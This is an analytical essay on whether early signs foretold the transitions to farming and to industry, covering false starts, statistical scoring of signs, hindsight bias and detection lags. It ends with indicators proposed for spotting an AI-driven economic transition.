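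Inequality could also rise when incomes did not. In *Growing apart in early modern Europe?* (2016), Guido Alfani and Wouter Ryckbosch used tax records to compare central and northern Italy with the Low Countries between 1500 and 1800. They found that inequality rose in both regions, although the Italian economy stagnated for much of the period and the Dutch economy grew rapidly in its first half. Tax records often miss people who owned nothing, so the exact levels are uncertain, but growth is unlikely to be the only cause of such similar trends. Rising inequality would have been a misleading sign of coming industrialisation in Italy, which industrialised long after England.

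## Ordering the signs and testing them against false starts

New techniques and changes in where people lived came before both transitions, and inequality rose after both. The other signs came early in one transition but not in the other. The table gives the timing of each sign relative to 9700 BC for farming in southwest Asia and 1760 for industry in England. It splits population into two signs, where people lived and how many there were.

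| Sign | Farming, from 9700 BC | Confidence in the date | Industry, from 1760 | Confidence in the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where people lived | Leads by about 2,800 years (Natufian hamlets) | High | Leads by a century or more (growth of towns) | Moderate, as there is no clear turning point |
| Number of people | Lags by about 2,400 years (very large villages) | Low, as villages may only have merged | Leads by about 30 years (lasting growth resumes) | High, but the pace was ordinary until 1800 |
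| Energy use | Coincident (cereals begin to dominate gathered grains) | Low, as few sites have evidence | Leads by about 100 years (coal supplies a third of energy) | Moderate, as it could be decades out |
| Invention | Leads by over 11,000 years (grinding tools) | High | Leads by at least 50 years (falling watch prices) | Moderate, as it covers one trade |
| Institutions | Lags by about 1,200 years (food stores in and around houses) | Low, as stores may not show ownership | Leads by 72 years (settlement of 1688) | High, but its effect on growth is doubtful |
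| Inequality | Lags by 2,700 years or more | Moderate | Lags by up to about 40 years | Low, as it depends on three social tables |

Only three of the six rows show the same order in both transitions. If a coin toss decided whether each sign came early, three matches would be the most likely result, so the table is weak evidence for any general order. The late rise in inequality is the most credible match, because house sizes from many regions support it in the transition to farming.

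The signs appeared thousands of years before farming and decades before industry. Some of this difference comes from the evidence, since archaeologists could hardly detect a lead of 50 years in 9700 BC. Also, if English growth began in 1600, most of the signs of industry would no longer come before it.

Both farming and industry also had many false starts.

### Foragers who settled and stored food but did not farm

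The earliest false start may have been at Ohalo II, the settled camp from about 23,000 years ago. *The Origin of Cultivation and Proto-Weeds, Long Before Neolithic Farming* reports that 13 species that now grow as weeds make up 10.5 percent of the roughly 150,000 seeds and fruits from the site. Rough scars typical of domesticated cereals appeared on 25 percent of 148 pieces of wheat ear and 36 percent of 320 pieces of barley. By this measure alone, the wheat looked about as domesticated as wheat from Nevalı Çori more than 12,000 years later.

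The proposed explanation is that a brief trial of cultivation favoured ears that stayed whole, and that the change disappeared when the trial ended. People might instead have gathered the cereals and weeds in the wild. Archaeologists also lack plant remains from sites dating to just afterwards, so cultivation could have continued undetected for a while. In any of these cases, lasting farming began much later.

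The Natufians came much closer, but many of them became mobile again during the dry spell before 9700 BC. Mice provide separate evidence, because house mice thrive where people stay in one place. Archaeology's *Mice May Have Lived With Humans Long Before Farming* reports that wild mice displaced house mice when the Natufians began moving again. By the time farming began, house mice made up 80 percent of the mice.

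In the Negev and northern Sinai, settled life failed completely. According to Bar-Yosef, people there adapted to the drier climate by developing a new, probably more efficient type of arrowhead, but they disappeared within two or three centuries. The area then stayed almost empty for about a thousand years.

Not everyone returned to a mobile life, however. In *Nahal Ein Gev II, a Late Natufian Community*, Grosman, Munro and colleagues (2016) describe a village near the Sea of Galilee dating to between about 10,600 and 10,000 BC. The site covered roughly 60 by 60 metres, with the walls of at least eight stone structures and deposits two metres deep. Grosman and colleagues conclude that people in the Jordan Valley remained settled through the dry spell.

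Any count of false starts needs a time limit for the transition to follow. Natufian settlement, for example, would count as a false start if the forecast had been farming within 1,000 years of the first hamlets, but not if it had been farming within 3,000 years.

No reasonable time limit would help with the Jōmon people of Japan. Their culture began about 16,000 years ago and lasted more than 10,000 years, according to *Demographic history of the Jomon people*. They made pottery, lived in pit houses and ate mostly chestnuts, acorns and other nuts, along with game and fish. *Divergent demographic responses to the Kikai-Akahoya volcanic catastrophe in mid-Holocene Japan* describes how they shifted repeatedly between mobile and settled life, and relied on stored food more at some times than others, without specialised farming.

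The Jōmon population also grew without this leading to farming. *Summed Probability Distribution of 14C Dates Suggests Regional Divergences* (Crema, Habu and colleagues, 2016) used 1,433 radiocarbon dates from three regions of eastern Japan and found that population in all three grew from about 7,000 years ago and had fallen substantially by about 3,500 years ago. On the northern island of Hokkaido, archaeologists have found 966 sites from the Early Jōmon period, 2,766 from the Middle and 1,598 from the Late. Adjusted for the length of each period, the number of sites per century roughly quadrupled and then halved.

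The northwest coast of North America had even more of the signs. Rorabaugh (2023), in *Assessing population dynamics in the Central Salish Sea*, analysed 538 radiocarbon dates from 142 sites in Washington state. The dates suggest that the population grew on the mainland coast between 3,200 and 2,800 years ago, and in the nearby San Juan Islands between 2,600 and 2,200 years ago. Between 3,200 and 1,000 years ago, people moved from small houses to large villages of plank houses, stored food and developed ownership of resources. Burials suggest that rank was hereditary by about 2,000 years ago. Further north, Ames (2001), in *Slaves, Chiefs and Labour on the Northern Northwest Coast*, traces an elite back at least 3,000 years.

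People there had settled villages, a growing population, food stores, property and inequality, yet they still lived mainly on wild foods when Europeans arrived. They managed some wild resources, so the line between foraging and farming is somewhat blurred. But the case is strong evidence against treating property or inequality as a sign that farming is near.

Ames compares the northwest coast with three other regions of western North America where foraging societies also became socially and economically complex: Kodiak Island, the inland plateau and the coast of southern California. *The economics of early inequality* adds that settled foraging developed in many parts of the world soon after the last ice age.

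### Economies that flourished without industrialising

Many economies before 1800 also grew impressively for a time. Goldstone (2002), in *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history*, uses the word "efflorescence" for a spurt in which population, living standards, towns and technology advance together. His examples include medieval Europe, the seventeenth-century Dutch Republic and China under the Qing dynasty (from 1644). None of these spurts led to an industrial society.

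In heavy industry, the most striking false start came earlier, under China's Song dynasty (960–1279). Ironmakers in northern China burned coal on a large scale centuries before English ones did. The historian Robert Hartwell estimated from tax records that China produced about 125,000 tons of iron in 1078, more than Britain produced in the 1780s. Other historians have disputed his method, because tax records are an uncertain guide to output. Even if his estimate is right, China had perhaps 90 million people, so it made only about 1.4 kilograms per person, compared with roughly 7 in Britain. Output per person would have been a less misleading sign than total output.

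The Dutch Republic showed several of England's signs earlier or more strongly. It was far more urban, and its cities burned peat, which, like coal, is a stock of energy. Boats could deliver the peat cheaply by canal.

Dutch wages were high too. In *Why and where did modern economic growth begin?*, Goldstone (2015) uses Robert Allen's "welfare ratios", which divide a labourer's income by the cost of subsistence. For 1650 to 1699, the ratio was 4.33 in Amsterdam, 3.49 in London and 2.99 in Delhi, so London was closer to Delhi than to Amsterdam. Outside the great capitals, the ratio was 2.03 in southern English towns, 1.99 in Milan and 2.17 in the lower Yangzi region of China. A forecaster in 1700 who relied on wages would have picked the Dutch Republic, and would have had no reason to favour the towns of southern England over the lower Yangzi.

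Peer Vries, whose book Goldstone was reviewing, thinks England was already clearly richer than China by 1700. Goldstone accepts that English towns moved ahead of the Yangzi region in the eighteenth century. But a lead that appeared only then would have given a much later warning. High wages in Amsterdam are still a false start even if Vries is right about China.

The lower Yangzi is also the best-documented case here of a rural manufacturing district that didn't mechanise. Its humid air suited cotton spinning, but much of the cotton grew in the dry north, where thread became brittle. So farmers' wives in the Yangzi region spun and wove northern cotton, and their families sold the cloth across China and abroad. In the eighteenth century, northern households learned to spin in damp cellars. British machine-made textiles later reduced foreign demand for the cloth.

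Between the 1810s and the 1820s, the price of raw cotton probably doubled while the price of cloth fell by 40 percent. Suppose a piece of cloth had sold for 100 coins and contained cotton worth 25, leaving 75 for the spinner and weaver. After these price changes, the cloth would sell for 60 and the cotton would cost 50, leaving 10. Families kept spinning because the women could not easily leave home for other work and the men still earned a good living from farming. A large rural textile industry could therefore be followed by either mechanisation, as in parts of England, or decline.

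Goldstone argues that three things set Britain apart: engines that turned fossil fuel into motion, the use of experimental science to solve practical problems, and a culture in which craftsmen and entrepreneurs knew some of that science. He thinks they came together only in Britain and probably would not have elsewhere. These are more specific signs than growth, towns or high wages, and none of his efflorescences had all three.

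This account of what set Britain apart is plausible, but it has limited value for prediction. Enough conditions will single out any country, and Goldstone chose these three knowing which country industrialised. Steam engines were also part of the Industrial Revolution itself, so finding them in widespread use is closer to observing the transition than to predicting it. The spread of experimental science among craftsmen is a better candidate for an early sign, although its beginning is hard to date.

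### How to score a sign

A forecaster needs to know how often a sign appears before a transition and how often it appears without one. Suppose 1 economy in 50 will go through a transition within a given period, and the sign is present before every transition but also in 3 of every 10 other economies. Among 500 economies, 10 would have a transition, all with the sign. Of the other 490, 147 would also have it. An economy with the sign would therefore have a 10 in 157 chance of a transition, or about 6 percent.

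The general formula is

chance of a transition, given the sign = h × p / [h × p + f × (1 − p)]

where p is the chance before looking for the sign, h is the hit rate (the share of transitions that the sign precedes) and f is the false-alarm rate (the share of other economies that have the sign). The ratio h/f works as a reliability score. Here it is 1/0.3, or about 3.3. A sign with a score of 1 is useless, because it is equally common with and without a transition. To raise a 1-in-50 chance to an even one, a sign would need a score of 49, which means that it could appear in only about 2 percent of other economies even if it never missed a transition.

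Several signs together can give stronger evidence than one, but only if they are not all effects of the same thing. Two unrelated signs that each score 3.3 would raise the chance from 2 percent to about 18 percent. If the two always appear together, the second adds nothing and the chance rises only to 6 percent. This is a serious problem for the signs of industry, because population, towns, living standards and technology all rise together in an efflorescence.

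Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik (2005), in *Growth Accelerations*, ran this kind of test on modern economies. They looked for cases since the 1950s where a country's growth per head rose by at least two percentage points, to at least 3.5 percent a year, for eight years. To exclude recoveries, they also required income to exceed its earlier peak. They found 83 accelerations, which implies that a country had about a 2.8 percent chance of one starting each year.

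Changes of political regime came before about half of these accelerations, but only 13.9 percent of regime changes were followed by one within the time allowed, about seven years. For economic liberalisation, such as opening a country to trade, the figure was 18.8 percent. If the chance of an acceleration starting in any given year is 2.8 percent, roughly 18 percent of all seven-year periods would contain the start of one. By this rough calculation, neither sign did noticeably better than chance. In the fuller statistical model that Hausmann and colleagues used, however, a regime change made an acceleration about 5 percentage points more likely.

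Many accelerations were false starts. Of the 69 that Hausmann and colleagues could follow for another ten years, 32 slowed to less than 2 percent growth a year. *A new approach for identifying growth accelerations* criticises their definition for including brief surges after deep downturns, such as one in Zimbabwe from 1968. All these episodes were far smaller than a change of growth regime, but there were enough of them to measure both hits and false alarms.

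### A dozen origins of farming and one of industry

Farming arose independently perhaps a dozen times, so researchers can check whether a sign seen in one region also appeared in others. If a sign came before all twelve origins, it probably precedes at least 78 percent of such transitions, since a lower rate would produce a perfect record less than 5 percent of the time. For a sign seen before a single transition, such as the Industrial Revolution in England, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 5 percent, so the sign could be one that usually fails to appear.

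Population grew before the first crops appeared in eastern North America, but no similar growth is known from northern China or the tropical lowlands of Central and South America. These comparisons weaken the case for population growth as an early sign of farming, which might have looked like a general requirement from eastern North America alone. The separate origins of farming are still not fully independent tests, because several followed the same worldwide change in climate at the end of the last ice age.

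Later industrialisation elsewhere doesn't provide the same kind of replication, because Belgium, Germany and other countries could import British machines, hire British workers and copy what had succeeded. Their experience can show what helps a country catch up, but it is much weaker evidence of what comes before an industrial revolution with no model to follow.

False-alarm rates are uncertain too. If researchers examined only ten economies without a transition and found the sign in three, the true rate could plausibly be from 7 to 65 percent. The chance of a transition in the earlier example would then be between 3 and 23 percent, rather than 6 percent.

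It is also unclear which economies to count. Song and Qing China could be one case or two, and a region such as the lower Yangzi could count separately from the rest of the country. Historians write about efflorescences because they are remarkable, so a list of famous ones leaves out the many economies that showed no signs and had no transition. A false-alarm rate calculated from that list would be too high. Scoring any of the historical signs would require a list of economies chosen without regard to the signs or the outcome, and nobody appears to have compiled one.

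### Why known successes make signs look better

The opposite bias comes from starting with a transition and searching backwards for what preceded it. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) demonstrates the problem with a simulated animal population in which births and deaths occurred at random and conditions never changed. The population usually stayed near a stable level, but in 266 runs it collapsed by chance.

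Boettiger and Hastings then checked the period just before each collapse for two standard warning signs, larger fluctuations and greater similarity between successive observations. Both signs appeared more often before the collapses than in a random sample of runs, although nothing had been pushing the population towards collapse. The population could leave its stable level only through a rapid streak of bad luck, which resembles a trend. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) adds that any large chance swing can produce the same misleading signs, even if no collapse follows.

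The prosecutor's fallacy takes its name from criminal trials. A prosecutor may show that an innocent person would be very unlikely to match a description, but in a city of millions, several innocent people may match it. Similarly, a sign that is rare in any one economy may still appear by chance in the economy a historian has chosen to study.

Historians have searched England's past for early signs of the Industrial Revolution for more than a century. Suppose a historian examines 20 unrelated series, each with a 30 percent chance of rising in any half-century. About six would rise in the 50 years before 1760 even if none was related to the Industrial Revolution. Any of those six could then become the basis of a theory, while the other 14 would receive little attention.

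Goldstone (2015) gives an example of how easily such theories arise. Some scholars credit Europe's success to competition between its many states. But wars were expensive and destructive, so if China had industrialised first, historians could have credited its low taxes and large unified market, and blamed war for holding Europe back.

Experiments avoid this bias because researchers can observe every run, including those in which nothing happens. Historians can't run experiments on past economies, but they can reduce the bias by choosing a sign, a threshold and a time limit before looking at the outcomes, then applying them to every economy with adequate records.

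## Whether the signs could have been seen at the time

A sign can warn people only if they can see it at the time. Most of the figures now used to describe England's industrialization come from data series that historians built long afterwards. The leading economists who lived through the change did not expect growth to last.

### Why the classical economists expected growth to end

Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo published their best-known works between 1776 and 1817, while coal use was speeding up and steam engines were entering factories. All three ruled out prolonged growth. According to the VoxEU summary of Wrigley's research, they reasoned that labour and capital could increase without an obvious limit, but the land that supplied food, fuel and most raw materials could not. Producing more of almost anything therefore meant farming worse land or working the same land harder,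 and eventually both wages and profits would fall. Ricardo thought the resulting standstill would "necessarily be rendered permanent by the laws of nature".

The argument fitted earlier experience. English wages and population in 1630 were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, and the Dutch Republic had grown rich without industrialising. Wrigley argues that the three economists described just what had happened in previous periods of industrial advance, according to *Britons who saw coal fuel nation's rise and rise*, a Times Higher Education review of his work. They were also right about the limits of an economy without coal. Making the mid-nineteenth century's iron with charcoal would have required enough woodland to cover all of Britain.

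A run of good decades could not have ruled out later hardship. *The Invisible Cliff* models farming populations that start with plenty of land. People live comfortably and multiply at a constant rate until a short transition to lasting hardship, and they have few ways of detecting the limit of what their land can support more than several generations ahead. A prosperous England in 1780 could therefore have been either escaping its limit or approaching it.

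The economists wrongly assumed that production would always depend on land for its energy. The coal trade was easy to see, since by the end of the seventeenth century it occupied about half the tonnage of the merchant navy, and Smith had noticed the fall in watch prices. But coal mostly supplied heat, and their theory gave them no reason to see it as a way around the shortage of land. Wrigley writes that people generally dismissed the possibility of a transformation as "idle optimism", and that only the later generation of Karl Marx understood what had happened. That was around the middle of the nineteenth century, some eighty years after the traditional start of the Industrial Revolution, when coal supplied about nine-tenths of the country's energy.

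### What people could have counted

An official in 1800 who wanted to look for signs of a transition would have had some useful records, but few national totals.

| Sign | Available by 1800 | Not available until later |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Patent records | Scores for the quality of patents (2020) |
| Energy use | Coal shipments | Total energy use from all sources (early 21st century) |
| Institutions | Interest on government debt | Average returns on private land (modern research) |
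| Population | Registers for single parishes | First census (1801); reliable totals for earlier years (late 20th century) |
| Work outside farming | Individual wills | Occupations from hundreds of thousands of wills (2018) |
| Wages and productivity | Local pay and prices | Long national series (mostly 21st century) |
| Inequality | Social tables for 1688 and 1759 | Gini coefficients from those tables (1980s) |

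The available records covered patents, coal and interest rates, all of which were flawed guides before 1760. Coal's share of energy use was more informative, but nobody could calculate it without estimating the energy from firewood, food and fodder.

In the preface to *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), Ricardo called the division of output between rent, profit and wages the principal problem of economics, and complained that earlier writers gave very little satisfactory information about it.

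The first farmers had no records, and the change was probably too slow for anyone to notice. If the share of domesticated ears in a region's fields rose steadily from 10 to 90 percent over 2,000 years, it rose by only 2 percentage points in a 50-year lifetime. People could see a new silo or a larger village, but they had no earlier transition to compare these changes with.

### Estimates that keep changing

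Modern researchers have far better evidence than people had at the time, yet their estimates still change by more than the size of many of the signs they are looking for. In 1981, the economic historian Charles Feinstein estimated that British productivity growth jumped from 0.2 percent a year before 1800 to 1.3 percent between 1800 and 1830, then fell back to 0.8 percent. After Crafts and Harley cut the estimates of industrial growth, this surge and slowdown became a gradual acceleration. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) gives 0.3 percent a year for 1780 to 1831 and 0.75 percent for the next four decades. Allen's later figure for 1800 to 1830, 0.69 percent, is about halfway between Feinstein's 1.3 percent and Crafts's 0.3 percent.

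The estimates by Bouscasse and colleagues changed even more within four years.

| Version | Growth per decade in the first period | Growth per decade in the second period |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, March 2021 | 4% (1600–1810) | 18% (after 1810) |
| Slides, November 2022 | 3% (1600–1760) | 4% (after 1760) |
| Draft, March 2023 | 3% (1600–1760) | 6% (1770–1860) |
| Published article, 2025 | 2% (1600–1800) | 5% (1810–1860) |

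In the 2021 version of their paper, Bouscasse and colleagues found that productivity growth more than quadrupled with the Industrial Revolution, to 18 percent a decade. At that rate productivity would double in about 42 years, compared with about 140 years at the revised estimate of 5 percent. According to the 2023 draft, most of the difference comes from allowing for land's falling importance. Their finding that productivity growth began around 1600 survived every revision, so in this case the date was more robust than the size of the change.

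In a January 2024 draft based on 173,031 printed works, Almelhem and colleagues found that scientific and religious language separated in the seventeenth century, with little overlap by the 1650s. The published version moved the separation to the mid-eighteenth century, so a sign that had seemed to come at least a century before 1760 now came about ten years before it.

These revisions make a lead time of a few decades hard to trust when it comes from a single reconstructed series. They don't mean the latest figures are wrong, and the later versions use better methods or more data. A forecaster at the time would have had much rougher data.

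### How long faster growth takes to confirm

Even someone with accurate annual figures would need time to tell faster growth from a few lucky years. Suppose growth varies randomly from year to year with a standard deviation of σ, and its average then rises by δ. The average over n years has a standard error of σ/√n. If an observer waits until the rise equals z standard errors, the wait in years is

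n = (zσ/δ)²

A common choice is z = 2, which gives roughly 95 percent confidence. If yearly noise is 2 percentage points, a 1-point rise in growth takes (2 × 2 / 1)² = 16 years to confirm. A 5-point rise takes 0.64 years, or about eight months.

This calculation assumes that the observer knows the old average exactly, knows when the change began and receives accurate figures at once. It also assumes that random variation in one year doesn't affect the next. If the observer has to estimate the old average from only the previous 32 years, the wait to detect a 1-point rise doubles from 16 years to 32. Even if the observer knows the old average exactly, the rise has only an even chance of passing the test after 16 years, because random variation is as likely to hide it as to exaggerate it.

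Pre-industrial economies were probably more volatile, since their output depended heavily on the harvest. With noise of 5 percentage points a year, an illustrative guess, the wait to detect a 1-point rise in growth lengthens to 100 years. That may be too pessimistic, because a normal harvest often follows a bad one, so growth rebounds. If every shock reversed itself, most of the errors would cancel and the wait would be only zσ/δ, or 10 years. Wars and plagues had longer effects, so the true wait was probably between the values in the last two columns of the table.

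| Rise in annual growth | Example | Wait with 2-point noise | Wait with 5-point noise | Wait with 5-point noise if shocks reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | English productivity after 1600 | 400 years | 2,500 years | 50 years |
| 0.7 points | British output after 1831 | 33 years | 204 years | 14 years |
| 1 point | Hypothetical | 16 years | 100 years | 10 years |
| 1.1 points | British output after 1780 | 13 years | 83 years | 9 years |
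| 5 points | Hypothetical | 8 months | 4 years | 2 years |

The two rises in British output are calculated from Crafts, who puts annual GDP growth at 0.6 percent in 1760–80, 1.7 percent in 1780–1831 and 2.4 percent in 1831–73. With 5-point noise, an observer with ideal data could have confirmed the first rise sometime between about 1790 and the 1860s. The start of productivity growth around 1600 would have been practically invisible for at least two generations. This helps explain why Smith, writing in 1776, had no reason to think that anything fundamental had changed.

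Except where shocks reverse, the wait to confirm an acceleration is proportional to the square of the noise, so halving the noise cuts the wait to a quarter. Steadier, narrower series are therefore better to watch than total output. A very large acceleration would also be quick to confirm, though it would already be under way by then.

### Steam before 1830

Steam power was growing quickly long before it had a visible effect on output. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. Figures in Crafts show that British steam power rose from 5,000 horsepower in 1760 to 35,000 in 1800 and 160,000 in 1830, doubling about every 14 years. Yet steam added only 0.01 percentage points to annual growth in output per worker between 1760 and 1800, and 0.02 points between 1800 and 1830. It then added 0.20 points between 1830 and 1850, and 0.38 points between 1850 and 1870.

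The method behind these estimates shows why the gains came late. An input's contribution to growth is roughly its growth rate multiplied by its share of income. Between 1800 and 1830, steam power per worker grew by 3.9 percent a year, but income from steam engines was only 0.4 percent of national income, so the contribution was 0.004 × 3.9, or about 0.02 percentage points a year. Between 1850 and 1870, steam power per worker grew somewhat faster, at 5.2 percent a year, and the income share had tripled to 1.2 percent, so the contribution rose to about 0.06 points. Cheaper steam power added about as much again, and railways added more than these two contributions combined.

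Steam engines spread slowly because water power was still cheap for many purposes. In a typical Manchester textile mill, steam power cost about £20 per horsepower a year to run in both 1800 and 1830. High-pressure engines and better boilers then reduced the cost to £13 by 1850 and £8 by 1870. *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004) concludes that steam's greatest effect on growth came about a century after Watt's invention.

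These figures leave out any gains that steam made possible in other parts of the economy. Crafts argues that such gains were negligible before 1850, partly because inventors first developed the major advances in textile machinery for other power sources. If these gains were larger than he thinks, steam's effect on output would have come earlier.

Counting steam engines would have been far more useful than waiting for total output to respond. With noise of 2 points, the basic formula gives a wait of 40,000 years to confirm an effect of 0.02 points. But nobody was counting engines systematically, and the records are incomplete between 1800, when Watt's patent expired, and 1838, when the government began collecting returns from factories. Anyone reading a census of engines would also have needed some idea of what the engines might eventually do.

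### Slower recovery as a general warning

Some researchers have looked for a warning sign that an observer could use without knowing in advance that coal or engines mattered. They draw on critical slowing down, the idea that a system close to a sudden change takes longer to recover from small disturbances. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) compares the system to a ball in a valley. As the valley gets shallower, the ball rolls back more slowly after each push, and a smaller push can send it out of the valley.

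A simple version of this is

x(t) = ρ × x(t − 1) + a random shock

where x is the distance from normal and ρ is the share of that distance left after one period. As ρ approaches 1, each observation looks more like the one before, so autocorrelation rises. Variance also rises, because it is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ²). If ρ increases from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance becomes about four times as large, even though the shocks are no bigger.

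Downey, Haas and Shennan (2016), in *European Neolithic societies showed early warning signals of population collapse*, looked for this pattern among Europe's early farmers. After farming arrived, populations in many regions grew quickly and then collapsed. Using curves based on radiocarbon dates, they found rising autocorrelation and variance before the collapse in seven of nine regions. In the Paris Basin, the population fell sharply about 6,225 years ago. IFLScience reports that warning signs appeared there about 6,800 and 6,300 years ago, or about 575 and 75 years before the fall, which is too wide a range to show much about when a collapse would come.

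Radiocarbon curves are poorly suited to this test. Calibration spreads each date over many years, so neighbouring points on the curve are autocorrelated even if the population is not, and this effect is stronger in some centuries than in others. Downey, Haas and Shennan ran simulations and concluded that this effect, uneven sampling and the loss of older material were unlikely to explain their results.

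Other evidence confirms that early farming populations sometimes collapsed. *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* finds the same pattern in counts of settlements. Pollen data in *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin* show forest growing back between 2900 and 2500 BC, which suggests that people had abandoned fields and pastures. This was well over a thousand years after the collapse that Downey, Haas and Shennan studied. Both records support the idea that large declines happened, but they are too coarse to confirm the small fluctuations on which the warning depends.

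Scheffer and colleagues avoided the dating problem by using tree rings, which show the exact year people cut timber for building. They examined five major changes in Pueblo society in what is now the southwestern United States. Autocorrelation and variance in tree-cutting rose before four of them. Based on 1,000 randomised versions of the data, the probability of such a consistent rise in autocorrelation was 0.0038. The exception was the most dramatic change, at the end of the thirteenth century, when the remaining farmers left the region.

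Both studies looked for signals before known upheavals, so they could have the bias that Boettiger and Hastings demonstrated with simulated populations. Neither study included a comparison set of stable societies, which would show how often the signals occur without a collapse.

Tests in other fields give little reason to expect a low false-alarm rate:

- *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* finds that variability in financial markets rose before every known crash it examined, but also seven times when no crash followed. Critical slowing down itself did not appear before the crashes.
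- *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) checked whether the signals could distinguish honey bee colonies that later collapsed from those that survived, and found no warning that a beekeeper could act on.
- Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify whole classes of systems that always produce the signals without ever going through a sudden change.

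The signals can also be absent before a major change. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013) show this in fairly simple ecological models in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*. *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave* finds that most indicators fell instead of rising before Europe's second wave. In its simulations, the signals worked less well when conditions changed quickly and the system had little time to settle after the previous outbreak. This seriously limits their use for anticipating a fast transition.

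A collapse also differs from a lasting rise in growth. The theory applies best to a system that is losing its tendency to return to a stable state. A Malthusian economy has this tendency, since population and wages drift back towards their old levels after a plague. If industry was about to end it, one might expect recovery from shocks to slow down first.

Population recovery did slow down in England, but apparently too late to serve as a warning. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that before the Industrial Revolution, the population needed more than 100 years to recover half its losses, and that by 1860 it needed several hundred. Their model can't show whether the slowdown began before 1760, because it holds land's share constant until then. Two other studies of England put the half-recovery time at 107 and 431 years. Historians with centuries of data thus disagree by a factor of four about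 this quantity, and an observer at the time would have had to track it from one generation to the next.

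## Choosing signs to watch for an AI-driven transition

An AI-driven transition would let an economy grow without more human workers, just as industry let England's grow without more land. The most useful signs are therefore those showing how much production still depends on human labour.

The size of labour's share determines how much an economy gains from adding machines. Suppose a third of income goes to capital and two-thirds to labour, roughly as in rich countries today. Doubling the stock of machines without adding workers would then raise output by only about 26 percent. With a capital share of 90 percent, output would rise by 87 percent. With a share of 100 percent, output would double, and the extra output could be invested in the next doubling. Land's share of English income fell by nearly half in the century after 1760, which weakened the limit land had placed on growth.

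The comparison between land and labour has limits. Land had only a few economic uses, mainly growing food, fuel and raw materials. People do thousands of different jobs, some of which may remain hard to automate long after the rest. A new energy source could therefore replace land more quickly than AI can replace labour.

### What the historical signs correspond to now

Each of the five families of historical signs has a rough modern equivalent.

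| Family | Sign before industry | Closest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Number of people | Amount of work AI systems do, especially in research |
| Energy use | Coal's share of energy | Data centres' share of electricity |
| Institutions | Property and patent law | Rules on what work AI may do and who is liable for it |
| Invention | Patents, watch prices | Length of tasks AI can complete, cost per task |
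| Inequality | Social tables, factor shares | Labour's share of income |

The analogy is weakest for population. In Kremer's model, a larger population invents more because it contains more potential inventors. AI might speed up invention quickly, but human population growth can't, because a child takes at least twenty years to become a researcher. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) describes a result by the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones that automating research tasks faster has the same effect on growth as faster population growth. The sign to watch is therefore the amount of research that AI does. This is harder to measure than population, because a thousand copies of one system may all make the same mistake or have to wait for the same experiments.

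Energy is a closer match, but coal replaced land directly, whereas electricity only powers the machines that might replace labour. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* gives a forecast that data centres' share of American electricity demand will rise from 4 percent in 2023 to between 7 and 12 percent by 2028. But efficiency gains could hide much of the growth in computing. The economist William Nordhaus calculates in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017) that the energy needed per computation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the ENIAC, an early electronic computer.

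An institutional sign is again useful only if it has a date and a predicted effect. The July 2025 US executive order to speed up data-centre permits qualifies, because it should lead to faster construction. Rules that let AI do licensed work without a human would be more relevant to whether labour stops limiting economic output, but they will probably arrive one profession at a time.

Inequality lagged behind both past transitions, but labour's share of income could be a better sign this time because it is more directly affected when machines replace workers. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* describes an argument by the researchers Trammell and Patel that, in the past, adding capital reduced the return on it, which kept capital's share of income in check. They argue that if machines can easily replace workers, the return falls more slowly and capital's share keeps growing.

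### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus (2021) turned this mechanism into a set of tests for an "economic singularity", by which he meant a time when growth exceeds 20 percent a year. In his 2017 draft, he argues that better computers alone aren't enough, because people can't eat electronic output and most production also needs labour, energy and materials. The outcome depends on how easily computing can replace those other inputs.

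Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily firms can replace labour with computing. If computing becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to labour and the elasticity is 1.25, firms use about 14 percent more computing per worker, so their spending on computing rises by about 3 percent relative to wages. If the elasticity is 0.5, they use only about 5 percent more, so relative spending on computing falls by about 5 percent, and computing becomes a smaller part of the economy as computers improve.

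Nordhaus's growth equation shows what follows from an elasticity above one:

growth of output = s × growth of effective capital + (1 − s) × growth of labour

Here s is capital's share of income, and effective capital is adjusted for quality, so a machine that is twice as good counts as two. If effective capital grows by 10 percent a year and the workforce is constant, output grows by 4 percent when s is 0.4 and by 8 percent when s is 0.8. The extra output then pays for more capital, which raises growth again. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10 percent a year, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. Hanson points out in *Failed Singularity Model* that this happens even though the rate of innovation never changes.

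The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a set of 12 indicators updated monthly, keeps three of Nordhaus's tests and drops three.

| Test | Reason to expect it | Nordhaus's finding in 2017 | Stanford's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (elasticity above one) | Growth can't accelerate in this way without it | Ambiguous, as estimates are close to one | Dropped: hard to estimate promptly |
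| Productivity growth rises | Capital that improves quickly carries more weight | Negative, as growth peaked in the 1950s | Kept |
| Capital's share of income rises | Firms shift spending from wages to machines | Positive | Kept |
| Capital rises ever faster relative to output | Effective capital multiplies | Negative, as the ratio had slowly fallen | Dropped: could move either way |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Computing and software replace other capital | Positive | Kept |
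| Productivity rises in ways official figures miss | Free or better digital goods escape measurement | Negative, with no surge in other industries | Dropped for now: no regular estimates |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. In his simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year once capital's share of income exceeds about 80 percent. If that share keeps rising at its recent rate of nearly half a percentage point a year, the United States would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. The test based on information capital gave a date more than a century away.

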